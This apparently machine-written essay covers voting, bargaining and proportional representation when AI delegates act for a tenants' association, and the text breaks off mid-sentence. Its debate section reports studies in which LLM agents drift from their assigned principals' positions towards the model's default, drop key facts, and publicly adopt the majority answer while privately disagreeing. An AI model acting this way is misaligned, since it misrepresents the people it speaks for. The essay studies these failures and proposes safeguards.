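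The 55 repair tenants may be similarly tempted to give the delegate only a brief interview, each assuming that the neighbours will describe the broken heating. The model also implies that a member whose views are close to the AI's default can do better with representatives than in person, because the other member holds back, which pulls the decision towards that default.

These are theoretical results for two people with one-dimensional preferences. The finding that nobody reveals everything follows directly from the assumption that full disclosure has an infinite cost. The model also rules out lying, which matters a great deal when the decision is an average, because Alice could pull the result much further her way by claiming a preference of 10.

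### Krier's bargaining club

People can also misreport the prices they would accept in private deals. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines personal AI agents negotiating everything from traffic to new buildings. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. To stop residents from holding out for excessive payments from a developer, he proposes that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier claims that owners do best by answering honestly, because overstating risks killing the deal and everyone gets the same price, so "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

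Krier's claim doesn't hold for the owner whose minimum sets the price. Suppose three owners have minimums of 10, 20 and 40, and all must accept a common price. The price is 40 each, or 120 in total. If the developer is willing to pay 180, the third owner can state a minimum of 60 and receive 60 instead of 40. The claim does hold for the other two as long as they state minimums below 40, because they can't change the price.

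The third owner also has little to lose, because at her honest figure she receives only her minimum and gains nothing from the deal. Suppose she knows that hers is the highest minimum, and thinks the developer's limit per owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Her expected gain from stating *p* is (p − 40)(1 − p/100), which is highest at p = 70. Stating 70 instead of 40 lowers the chance of a deal from 60 percent to 30 percent. Even if she isn't sure that she sets the price, overstating her minimum a little is worthwhile, because it affects the outcome only when she sets the price.

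Krier's reasoning would work if the developer needed any two of the three owners. The club could accept the two lowest figures and pay both owners 40, the figure of the owner left out. Neither could then raise the payment by overstating their own figure. The reasoning fails when all three must agree, because the highest figure then sets the price and the owner who gave it is also paid.

The essay proposes further safeguards against absurdly high demands. One is a fee equal to a percentage of the price each owner claims. At 10 percent, the third owner pays 2 more for raising her claim from 40 to 60, and gains 20 if the deal succeeds. She still gains on average by padding her figure if she thinks the chance of success is above 10 percent. A higher fee would discourage her but would also penalise owners who honestly place a high value on their homes. Owners who expect someone else to set the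 price could save money by understating their minimums.

Krier also suggests reducing the voting weight of owners who repeatedly make extreme demands, but this wouldn't deter someone who expects to negotiate only once. Finally, he proposes requiring any coalition that blocks a project to reimburse others for the benefits they lose. This would give the others a reason to exaggerate those benefits, so the software would have to check their figures too.

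### Why large groups are harder

An older result suggests that better software can't fully solve this problem. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and one person's value reveals nothing about another's. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to a yes that would benefit it overall goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that a yes would be beneficial.

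In Krier's club, a deal becomes less likely as the number of owners grows, even if everyone states their minimum honestly. Suppose owners' minimums are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, and the developer will pay up to 30 per owner. The average minimum is 20, so a deal would usually be worthwhile. But the developer must pay every owner the highest minimum. With three owners, the chance that all three minimums are 30 or less is 0.75³, or 42 percent. With 100 owners, it is less than one in a trillion.

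The club could instead pay each owner a different amount, but then every owner would have a direct reason to inflate their figure. In a large group, one person's figure is unlikely to determine whether the deal happens, so each owner can demand more at little risk, and their combined demands can exceed what the developer will pay.

Krier expects AI agents to remove most of the costs of finding people, negotiating and enforcing deals. That could make many small bargains possible, but it would not remove the obstacle here, which comes from private information combined with everyone's right to refuse. Krier also wants equal votes for some community decisions, which would remove the individual veto. But votes among three or more options would be open to the manipulation Gibbard and Satterthwaite described.

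### Fake and duplicate members

A member who can register more than once may not need to persuade anyone else to misreport. In the tenants' Borda count, two fake profiles that rank A first and D last would raise A to 201 points and leave D at 200. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Lenzi (2024), in *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism*, compares how common voting systems handle fake accounts. One person, one vote fails because each fake person gets a vote. Coin voting gives votes in proportion to the digital coins someone holds, so splitting coins between accounts gains nothing, but this system doesn't always choose the option with the highest total value. Quadratic voting, in which *v* votes cost *v*² credits, does better on total value but encourages duplicate accounts, because ten votes cost 100 credits from one account but only 10 when spread across ten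 accounts.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reports that only two kinds of voting rule resist both lying and fake names while treating all voters and all options alike and respecting unanimous wishes. Either one voter's support is enough to approve an option, or any voter can veto it.

A group can instead make change harder. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three genuine voters who want to keep things as they are and two fake ones who want change. If two of the genuine voters don't vote, change wins by two votes to one. Adding two virtual votes for the status quo reverses the result, but it also makes it harder for genuine voters to change anything.

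If everyone votes and a share σ of the members may be fake, a proposal needs more than (1 + σ)/2 of the votes to guarantee that most genuine members support it. With 10 fakes among 100 members, that means at least 56 votes. Genuine members can reach the threshold on their own only if fewer than a third of the members are fake, which matches the limit that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports. A tenants' association can more simply check each profile against a lease, but an online group that knows its members only by their accounts can't, and AI makes it easy to write convincing profiles for people who don't exist.

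### When personal delegates face the same problem

Gibbard's theorem still applies when every tenant has a personal delegate, if the delegates choose one package for everyone. Only who misreports changes. Suppose five repair tenants have already ranked D third, and a sixth has a delegate that always submits the ranking she gives it. She can gain by lying to it. If the delegate may vote strategically, she can tell it her true ranking, and it will submit the false one for her.

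Dube (2026) shows in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that the most a person can gain by misreporting to their own agent is the difference in value between the best action they could steer it towards and the action it takes when they are honest. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when it already leads the agent to take that best action.

A user may gain by misreporting their preferences even to an agent that tries to maximise their reported payoff, because the agent may not consider how other agents will react. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analysed two firms whose learning agents repeatedly decide how much to produce. If one firm tells its agent that its costs are lower than they are, the agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's profit rises by 12.5 percent. But if both firms misreport, they reach an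 equilibrium in which each earns 28 percent less than if both had been honest. In another game they analysed, misreporting left both users better off.

Members gain nothing by misreporting their preferences when a delegate's choice affects only its own principal. For example, if the landlord offers each flat a fixed choice between repairs and lower rent, a tenant has no reason to mislead a delegate that picks whichever she prefers. But she can gain by misleading it if the terms depend on what other delegates demand.

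*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested language-model agents in markets that match people with jobs or school places. The agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human participants in comparable experiments. However, a rule that never rewards lying didn't always produce more truthful reports than one that sometimes does. The agents' honesty may therefore depend as much on their habits or instructions as on the incentives, and a user who wants to win could change the instructions.

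*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct test with 600 small elections. In half of them, one voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The paper doesn't report results for any language model. A delegate that can run code and see the other ballots should be able to find the best misreport easily, since four packages have only 24 possible rankings and it can try them all.

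## What happens to minorities and dissenters

Even with honest profiles, a delegate that adds up the tenants' scores presses for A, which gives the 15 lift tenants nothing. A minority is a bloc too small to win a majority vote, so the rent and lift blocs are both minorities. A dissenter is a member of any bloc, including the largest, who rejects the group's decision or rejects being represented by the delegate at all.

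A minority's view can disappear in three ways, and each needs its own measure.

| How the view is lost | In the tenants' association | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The rule outvotes it | The lift tenants make their case and A wins anyway | The bloc's average score and its share of decisions won |
| A summary omits it | The delegate's brief never mentions a lift | Whether the bloc's position survives in the text |
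| The model replaces it with its own default | A lift tenant's agent ends up arguing for repairs | How often agents abandon their principals' positions for the model's usual answer |

Solving one of these problems leaves the others in place. An accurate summary, for instance, can't help a bloc that loses every vote.

### Twenty decisions instead of one

Groups that make many decisions can divide them among their members. Suppose the association negotiates with the landlord 20 times. Each time, the landlord offers four new packages, and the blocs give them exactly the same scores as before.

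| How the association decides | Times it picks A, B, C, D | Repair bloc's average | Rent bloc's average | Lift bloc's average | Total points per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 610 |
| Turns in proportion to size | 11, 6, 3, 0 | 6.4 | 4.25 | 2.1 | 511 |
| The compromise every time | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 585 |

Majority rule gives the blocs 20, 0 and 0 wins. Proportional turns give them 11, 6 and 3, which exactly matches their shares of the membership. Both minorities are better off with D every time, although they never get their favourite. Under turns, the lift tenants get 10 points from each of their three wins, 2 from each of the six B decisions and nothing from the other eleven. A group that counted only wins would choose turns and leave them with less than half the score they could have had.

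Taking turns helps most when no good compromise exists. If the landlord stopped offering D, taking turns would raise the lift tenants' average from 0 points under majority rule to 2.1, and the rent tenants' average from 2 to 4.25. If D were available but worth only 2 points to everyone, all three blocs would do better by taking turns than by choosing D. A delegate should therefore look for a package like D before it starts rotating among the blocs' preferences.

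### How much a minority can claim

Voting theorists have turned the idea of a fair share of decisions into exact conditions, known as justified representation. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, defines three versions for members who approve or reject each option. A bloc agrees on a decision if all its members approve at least one option in common. If a bloc S agrees on *t* decisions in a group of *n* members, its claim is

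⌊t · |S| / n⌋

where |S| is the size of the bloc and the brackets mean rounding down. The three versions differ in what they promise a bloc whose claim is at least 1:

- **Justified representation (JR):** at least one decision goes to an option that somebody in the bloc approves.
- **Proportional justified representation (PJR):** the number of such decisions is at least as large as the claim.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR):** at least one member of the bloc personally approves that many decisions.

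The lift tenants agree on all 20 decisions, so their claim is 20 × 15/100 = 3. JR guarantees them one lift, while PJR and EJR guarantee them three. If they agreed on only 10 decisions, their claim would fall to 1.

PJR and EJR differ when members of a bloc also have other preferences. The 30 rent tenants have a claim of 6. Suppose half of them would also accept new kitchens and the other half would also accept a garden. Three kitchens and three gardens would satisfy PJR, because somebody in the bloc likes each of the six results, but no rent tenant likes more than three. EJR requires at least one of them to like six. It doesn't require this for every member because, as AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) explains, guaranteeing that many to everyone in a bloc is sometimes impossible.

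*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) proved that the same claims can't be extended to slightly smaller blocs, because in some cases no sequence of decisions could satisfy all the claims. A lone dissenter gets little from these claims. In a group of 100, one person has a claim to a single decision only after 100 decisions.

Guaranteeing proportionality can reduce total approvals. Teh measures this loss by dividing the highest possible number of approvals by the highest number compatible with the guarantee. If the tenants approve only their favourites, majority rule collects 55 approvals in each of 20 decisions, or 1,100. JR requires one decision for each minority, which lowers the total to 1,035, a ratio of 1.06. PJR requires the full split of 11, 6 and 3, which lowers it to 830, a ratio of 1.33. Over 200 decisions, the ratio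 for JR would fall below 1.01, while the ratio for PJR would stay at 1.33. Teh proves that, in general, the ratio for JR approaches 1 when decisions far outnumber members, but the ratios for the stronger guarantees can stay well above 1 over many rounds.

Those are worst cases, and minorities may fare better in real elections. Chandak and colleagues applied several proportional rules to ballots from the 2022 general elections in 14 Colorado counties. One of them, proportional approval voting, counts a voter's first win as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then picks the set of results with the highest total across voters. It spread satisfaction more evenly than the usual method and hardly lowered the average.

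### Rules that keep a record

Proportional approval voting needs everyone's preferences for all decisions in advance, which a tenants' association won't have. Perpetual voting rules decide one question at a time and use the record of earlier results. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a simple kind in which a member's vote gains weight as that member loses decisions. Suppose a vote's weight is one plus the member's number of past losses. A wins the first decision with 55 votes. The rent tenants' votes then count double, so B wins the second by 60 to 55.

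Perpetual Phragmén adapts a nineteenth-century proposal for electing Sweden's parliament. Each decision creates a load of 1, which supporters of the winning option share. The rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest load. If the tenants approve only their favourites, a win for A adds 1/55 to each repair tenant's load, a win for B adds 1/30 to each rent tenant's, and a win for C adds 1/15 to each lift tenant's. A wins the first decision, B the second, and A the third and fourth. The lift tenants first win in the fifth or sixth decision, depending on how the association breaks a tie with the rent tenants. After 20 decisions, the blocs have 11, 6 and 3 wins.

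Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, distinguish such rules by whether they meet lower and upper quotas. A bloc of tenants should win at least its share of decisions rounded down, and at most its share rounded up. After 10 decisions the lift tenants' share is 1.5, so they should have one or two wins. A good rule should also ignore uncontroversial decisions. If everyone wants the front door mended, mending it shouldn't use up the lift tenants' turn.

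Asking a minority to wait is risky. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, a group of 100 makes ten decisions under the method of equal shares, which gives each member an equal budget to spend on decisions. For the first seven, 70 members want one thing and 30 want another. The 70 win all seven because they can split the cost among more people. By the time their budget runs out, the 30 no longer agree with one another, and none of them can afford a decision alone. They can end up with nothing, although PJR would have given them two wins. Perpetual Phragmén always satisfies PJR, and it can be used without knowing how many decisions remain.

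As in a single approval vote, the results also depend on how high a package must score before tenants approve it. If everyone approves D as well as their favourite, Perpetual Phragmén picks D all 20 times. If they approve only their favourites, the groups take turns getting them, and the lift tenants' average drops from 5 to 2.1. The repair tenants can exploit this by withholding their approval from D. If only they do so, the rule picks A 11 times and D nine times, which raises their average from 6 to 8.2 and lowers the lift tenants' to 2.25. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends this research to rankings, which need no approval cut-off.

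### Voting for absent members

All these rules assume that members turn up. A voter who misses a decision appears to approve nothing, so under Perpetual Phragmén they take on no load and return with more influence than voters who attended. Shah and colleagues, whose artificial delegates vote for absent members, studied this distortion in simulations.

Each simulation had 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, who made 50 decisions. Each decision had five options, each described by five features such as cost or feasibility. Voters gave each feature a personal weight and approved the options that scored above a threshold, usually about two of the five. When a voter was absent, a delegate estimated these weights from the voter's past approvals and voted accordingly. The results are averages over 100 simulations.

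Shah and colleagues measured quota compliance, the longest dry spell (the most consecutive decisions without a result the voter approved) and inequality of influence. To measure influence, they divided one unit equally among the supporters of each winning option. Under proportional turns, each repair tenant receives 11/55, each rent tenant 6/30 and each lift tenant 3/15, all equal to 0.2. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is therefore 0. Under majority rule it is 0.45.

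The delegates kept inequality and voters' waits between wins fairly stable until voters were missing more than half the decisions. Beyond that point, the delegates had too few past votes to learn from. Small minorities still waited a long time between wins, because they won few decisions under the rules to begin with.

Under ordinary approval voting, which ignores past results, absences sometimes made outcomes fairer instead, probably because the 6 could win when enough of the 14 were away. Giving every absent voter a delegate removes those chances. The same would happen in the tenants' association, where B can win only if enough repair tenants miss the meeting. So personal delegates can leave a minority worse off under plain majority rule.

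The simulations' assumptions favoured delegates. Voters' preferences never changed, voters didn't influence each other, and the delegates assumed the same kind of weighted scoring that the voters used. Minority voters were also no more likely to be absent than others. If the lift tenants worked more night shifts than their neighbours, they would need delegates more, but the delegates would have fewer of their votes to learn from.

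### One pooled model or many separate ones

Chandak and colleagues came closer to comparing a shared delegate with separate ones. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should endanger when it can't avoid harming someone. They trained a preference model for each of 197 countries and one pooled model on an equal number of answers from each country. They then tested the models on 100 decisions with 100 options each, chosen to provoke disagreement.

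Using separate country models did little for minorities until the voting rule changed as well. When the models voted and the most popular option won, the result matched the pooled model's choice in 84 percent of decisions. When a proportional rule combined the same votes, satisfaction was much more equal and the least satisfied quarter of countries did better. The experiment measured satisfaction by the models' predictions, so it doesn't show how real people would have judged the decisions.

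A shared delegate can also apply a proportional rule, provided it keeps each member's profile separate instead of blending them all into one set of average scores. The 100 tenants therefore don't need to pay for 100 agents to use a proportional rule.

### Which views a summary omits

A shared delegate that works from a summary may never consider a minority's view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study of 18 language models, found gaps in how well summaries covered self-described minorities. It also used software to identify minority opinions by their content, picking out those that were unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries covered these opinions less well by an average of 0.03 on the tariff question and 0.04 on the AI question.

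The two methods found mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10 percent. Those who considered themselves in the minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly. One wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs. Those with unusual opinions, like a respondent who used AI for help brewing kombucha, often didn't realise their opinions were unusual. The researchers suggest that summaries miss the first group because its members write less clearly or confidently, and the second because models concentrate on common themes.

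An association that checks its brief only for unusual requests could overlook a tenant who timidly asks for something ordinary. A better check is to ask every tenant whether the brief contains their main request. The share of each bloc who say yes measures how well the brief preserves minority positions.

### Agents that drop their positions in debate

Personal delegates avoid this summary, but they can still lose a minority's view if they debate before voting. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about an issue, assigned each a "yes" or "no" position and had them discuss the issue for three rounds. The issues were 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 questions based on news articles.

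The agents' positions became more alike with each round. The final majority matched the answer that the same language model gave when asked directly, without an assigned position, in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could communicate with one another. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would match about half the time, so the tendency towards the model's default answer is moderate but consistent.

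The discussions also lost information. After three rounds, 22 to 72 percent of the facts that mattered most to the issue no longer appeared in any agent's statements. Discussion itself caused much of the loss. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 percent of these facts when they all talked to one another, but only 19 percent over three rounds without interaction. Instructions to be stubborn kept positions more varied but did little to preserve these facts. A stubborn agent might keep demanding a lift but stop mentioning the best argument for it, that the tenant's mother can't manage the stairs.

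Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, examined how agreement forms. They asked each agent for its answer both publicly and in private, and counted how often an agent that had privately disagreed with the majority then stated the majority's answer. In their mathematical model, a small minority with the right answer can win the others over only if this withholding rate is below

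c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here *a* is the chance that an agent also changes its private answer when it publicly gives in, and γ is how strongly visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer. If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is about 0.55.

Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. Models that reason before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and switching off their reasoning improved the results of discussion. These tasks had correct answers, whereas a tenant who wants a lift isn't making a mistake that others could correct. The formula therefore doesn't apply to preferences, but the effect of the instructions may well. An association that tells its agents to "work towards harmony" could make the agents of tenants who want a lift keep quiet.

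Using different language models is another possible remedy. In Sela's *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), three agents debated three policy options. Seven other agents, each told to judge from a particular set of values, then ranked the options separately. Sela measured how strongly the seven agents' first choices clustered, on a scale from 0 percent for an even split to 100 percent for unanimity.

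| Policy question | Same model for every agent | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% |

In the housing case, one option won 23 of 25 runs when all the agents used the same model. With different models, two options won 15 and 12 of 35 runs, a third won 3, and 5 were ties. In the child welfare case, the same option still won 32 of 35 runs with different models.

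A model that misunderstands its instructions also adds variety, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean better representation. A stronger model checked whether the agents' reasoning reflected their assigned values. Among pairs of agents whose values should have conflicted, both agents reasoned faithfully in only 55 percent of pairs for child welfare and 45 percent for housing. Giving more weight to the agents that reasoned more faithfully reduced clustering to 40.8 percent for child welfare but raised it to 26.6 percent for housing, where the most faithful agents happened to favour the same option. Sela tested only two policy questions and used small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

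Wan and colleagues also found that mixing models from different families slowed the loss of important facts but did not stop it. After three rounds on the news questions, agents from three model families retained 60 percent of these facts, while agents from three versions of GPT retained 36 percent.

If the tenants' agents do debate, the association can record each agent's position beforehand and require the agent to get its tenant's approval before voting differently. The debate can still produce new proposals, but an agent can't change sides without its tenant knowing.

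### Protections within a shared arrangement

An association can write protections for minorities into its shared delegate's brief. The following comparison is based on the tenants' example, not on experiments.

| Protection | What it does for the 15 lift tenants | Does it help a lone dissenter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved rights | Blocks A if the list covers what they need | Yes, if the list covers the case |
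| A 60-vote supermajority | Nothing, if the other two blocs agree | No |
| One veto for each bloc | Lets them block A | No |
| A minority report | Puts their case before everyone | Yes, but it doesn't change the result |
| Exit | Lets them negotiate separately | Yes, if terms can differ between flats |

Reserved rights are protections that no majority can override. For example, the brief might forbid the delegate from accepting a deal that leaves a disabled tenant without step-free access. A tenant can rely on such a right without support from any other tenant. But a list of such rights covers only the problems its drafters foresaw, and a long list leaves the delegate with few concessions to offer.

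A supermajority requirement stops the repair bloc from acting alone, but the repair and rent blocs have 85 votes together. Over 20 decisions, they could agree on A nine times and B eleven times. The repair tenants would then average 6.15 points and the rent tenants 6.4, so both would do better than with D. The lift tenants would average 1.1. Only a threshold of 86 or more votes would let them block such a deal, and it would also give any other group of 15 that power.

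A minority report sets out what the losing bloc wanted and why. Its value depends on whether people take notice of visible disagreement. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. In an experiment with 127 people, unanimous AI agents changed participants' opinions faster and inflated their confidence, whereas a dissenting minority of agents slowed the change and encouraged more careful thought. The dissenters were AI agents, so a report by neighbours could have a different effect. The association should keep the report from the landlord, who could use it to exploit the division between the blocs.

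### When a bloc would rather leave

A bloc has reason to leave if its own delegate could get it a better deal. Economists say an outcome is in the core if no group of members could all do better by breaking away together. Suppose the repair, rent and lift blocs could get deals worth 6.5, 5 and 4 points per decision on their own.

| What the association does over 20 decisions | Repair, rent and lift averages | Who would leave |
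|---|---|---|
| A every time | 10, 2, 0 | Rent and lift blocs |
| Proportional turns | 6.4, 4.25, 2.1 | All three blocs |
| D every time | 6, 6, 5 | Repair bloc |
| D 17 times and A three times | 6.6, 5.4, 4.25 | Nobody |

A few decisions in the repair bloc's favour are enough to keep it in the association. But two blocs could also leave together. Suppose the landlord would offer A and B to the repair and rent tenants without the third bloc. These two blocs could then choose A 11 times and B nine times, averaging 6.85 and 5.6 respectively, which is better for both than the last row of the table. In that case no division of the 20 decisions would keep all three blocs together, which means the core would be empty.

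Exit therefore protects blocs that have good alternatives. If the landlord wouldn't negotiate with a bloc of 15 tenants, the majority can safely ignore their threat to leave the shared delegate. A dissenter who does leave still lives in the building. She can refuse new terms for her own flat, but she goes without a lift if her neighbours choose repairs instead.

### Vetoes without deadlock

Vetoes help a bloc that has no alternative to the group, but they can let a few people hold up everyone else. If each of the 100 tenants could block a deal, any one of them could demand a private favour in return for agreeing.

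Limiting the number of vetoes prevents this. If each of the three blocs may strike out one of the four packages, at least one always remains. The repair and rent tenants would strike out C, which both like least, and the lift tenants would strike out A. D would then beat B by 70 votes to 30. But blocs could still use their vetoes tactically. If the rent tenants expect the repair tenants to strike out C anyway, they can strike out D instead, which leaves only B, their favourite. Blocs would also have a reason to split in two to claim a second veto.

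The proportional veto core, the standard that Chooi and colleagues apply to AI-written group statements, removes the gain from splitting by tying vetoes to size. As *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) sets out, a bloc of *k* members in a group of *n* can veto

⌈m · k / n⌉ − 1

of *m* options, where the brackets mean rounding up. At least one option always survives, so no bloc can hold up everybody. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) adds that no scheme that treats members alike can rule out more options than this and still guarantee a survivor.

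This answers the objection about deadlock, but the safeguard is weak for small blocs. With four packages, the repair tenants can veto two, the rent tenants one and the lift tenants none. A and D both survive, and a majority vote would pick A. The lift tenants would get one veto only if there were seven packages, and it would be of little use if several were variations on A.

The association could instead choose among the survivors by having the tenants take turns striking out the package they like least. In the version that *Computing the proportional veto core* describes, each package starts with a stack of tokens, and the tenants remove tokens one at a time. The winner depends on the order of turns. D wins if the repair tenants go first, then the rent tenants, then the lift tenants, but A wins if that order is reversed.

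A veto that only delays a decision is simpler. If any bloc could postpone signing by two weeks, once per negotiation, the lift tenants would have time to propose ground-floor flats for people who can't manage the stairs. The repair tenants could still sign for A afterwards, so the lift tenants could use the delay to persuade them but not to extract a favour.

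## Using a few delegates instead of one or many

The tenants fall into three blocs, with identical scores within each bloc, so three delegates could represent them as accurately as a hundred. In a real group, views vary more gradually, and the group has to work out how many delegates it needs for every member to have one close to their own view.

Suppose members' views lie on a scale from 0 (spend none of the landlord's money on repairs) to 1 (spend all of it). With five delegates, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every member is within 0.1 of a delegate, whether the group has 100 members or a million.

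The number of delegates needed grows quickly when members differ on several questions. If they also disagree about how soon work should start, the group needs five positions on timing for each of the five on repairs, or 25 delegates. Putting everyone within a distance *r* of a delegate on each of *d* scales takes (1/(2r))^d delegates. With r = 0.1, three scales take 125 delegates, which is more than one per tenant, and five scales take 3,125. This assumes that members could hold any combination of views. If people who want repairs also tend to want them soon, nobody will hold many of the other combinations, and the group will need far fewer delegates.

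### Similar views, different votes

A delegate can hold almost the same view as a member and still vote differently. Suppose the landlord offers to spend none, half or all of the money on repairs, and everyone votes for the option closest to their view. A tenant who wants 22% spent on repairs would vote for none, but her nearest delegate, who wants 30%, would vote for half.

Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2020), in *Representative Proxy Voting*, therefore compare votes instead of views. Their model places the options, the members and the delegates (or proxies) on a line from 0 to 1. Each member passes their vote to the nearest delegate, which votes for the option nearest to itself. A set of delegates is θ-representative if, for a member *v* at any point on the line,

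|top(v) − top(p)| ≤ θ

where *p* is the member's nearest delegate and "top" means the favourite option. The five evenly spaced delegates fail this test for any tolerance θ below 0.5. Three delegates at 0, 0.5 and 1 pass it for every tolerance, because members switch delegates at exactly the points where they switch favourites. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that these points must coincide wherever two neighbouring options are more than θ apart.

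They give a simple method for placing the delegates:

1. Start at the leftmost option and find the furthest option within θ of it.
2. Draw a boundary halfway between that option and the next one.
3. Start again from the first option past the boundary, and continue until the last option is within θ of a starting point.
4. Put a delegate on the option at each side of every boundary.

All the options between two boundaries are within θ of each other, so a member's favourite can't be further than θ from the delegate's. For a tolerance of 0.1, this method never needs more than 18 delegates. If delegates may also stand between or beyond the options, 15 are always enough, and some sets of options need at least 10. A more elaborate algorithm finds the smallest possible number for any set of options, in time that grows polynomially with the number of options.

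The method uses only the options, so the delegates remain representative when members change their minds or move out. If each delegate casts one vote for every member it represents, and the voting rule picks a Condorcet winner, the outcome is within θ of what a direct vote would have produced.

But the tenants' four packages don't fit on a line. When people prefer nearer options on a line, nobody ranks the middle one of three last. By that test, D would have to lie between A and B, between A and C, and between B and C, which is impossible. Anshelevich and colleagues leave open how to place delegates in more dimensions.

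### A slate of statements

Written opinions don't fall on any obvious scale. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to group people without a scale. The method produces a short slate of statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint. A group could use each statement as the brief for one bloc delegate.

The method uses two kinds of query to the model. For a discriminative query, the model takes a member and a statement and predicts how highly the member would rate the statement. For a generative query, it takes a set of members and a number *r* and writes a statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the set is as high as possible. The statement has to please only one member if *r* is 1, but everyone if *r* is the size of the set.

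To divide *n* members among *k* statements, the method repeats three steps:

1. A generative query with r = n/k produces a statement that at least *n*/*k* of the remaining members should like.
2. Discriminative queries identify the *n*/*k* members who like it most.
3. The method assigns those members to the statement and removes them from the pool.

If the model answers perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation, which is related to the conditions for sharing out decisions fairly. Whenever at least *n*/*k* members would all rate the same statement at some level or higher, whether or not it is on the slate, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate at that level or higher.

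Suppose the tenants want five delegates and the only possible briefs are the four packages. Each delegate then represents 20 tenants.

| Delegates | Brief | Tenants represented |
|---|---|---|
| Two | A | 40 repair tenants |
| One | B | 20 rent tenants |
| Two | D | 15 repair, 10 rent and 15 lift tenants |

The 15 tenants who want a lift are too few to get a delegate for C, so they share delegates for the compromise. With seven delegates, each would need only 14 or 15 tenants, so one would argue for a lift.

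A generative query may have to cover more opinions than fit in the model's context window. Fish and colleagues proved that if preferences can take any form, guaranteeing a fair slate with smaller batches takes an exponential number of queries. If preferences have enough structure, random samples suffice, and their size doesn't depend on the number of members.

To test the method, the researchers asked 100 US residents about abortion policy. The model's predictions of their ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It put 86.7 percent of pairs of ratings in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model was good at writing a statement for a given group but bad at finding people who would agree, so the researchers used clustering software to find them.

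They then showed the five finished statements to 100 new people, matching each statement to 20 of them. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well", the middle of the scale. This is encouraging because the model had never read these people's opinions. But they were judging a description of their views, and might have been less satisfied with a delegate that had to make concessions for them.

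*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how much a model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, a group may get statements up to two points worse than the guarantee would otherwise allow. If the model finds statements with only 80 percent of the support of the best ones, a group must be 25 percent larger to be sure of representation. The paper also proves that no method can do better against errors in the ratings.

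Their version limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length make the group look evenly split. Their method gives the nine people's opinion 90 percent of the words.

### Covering every set of priorities

Members may agree on a list of goals but not on how much each one matters. Language model developers have this problem with qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and can't afford to train a separate model for every possible balance. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, a method for choosing a small set of models, or portfolio, that covers all these balances.

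Each user's priorities are a list of weights *w* that add up to 1, one for each of *d* goals. J(π, w) is the weighted score of model π, less any penalty for departing from the original model. A portfolio is good enough if, for every possible *w*, it contains a model with

J(π, w) ≥ (1 − ε) · best(w) − δ

where best(w) is the score of a model trained specially for those weights, and ε and δ are the permitted losses. PALM builds the portfolio in three stages.

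PALM lists a finite grid of weightings to check. Each step multiplies a weight by a constant factor, so small weights get finer steps, down to a minimum. This makes sense because raising a weight from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles a goal's importance, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 increases it by only 10%.

**Lazy search.** PALM trains a new model only if it can't prove that an existing one is good enough. Suppose the best possible score is 10 when only helpfulness counts and 8 when only harmlessness counts. With equal weights, no model can score more than 9, the average of the two. If an existing model already scores 8.8, it is within about 2 percent of the best, so PALM doesn't need to train another.

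**Pruning.** PALM then removes models whose weightings the others already cover.

Kim and colleagues proved that the portfolio never contains more than
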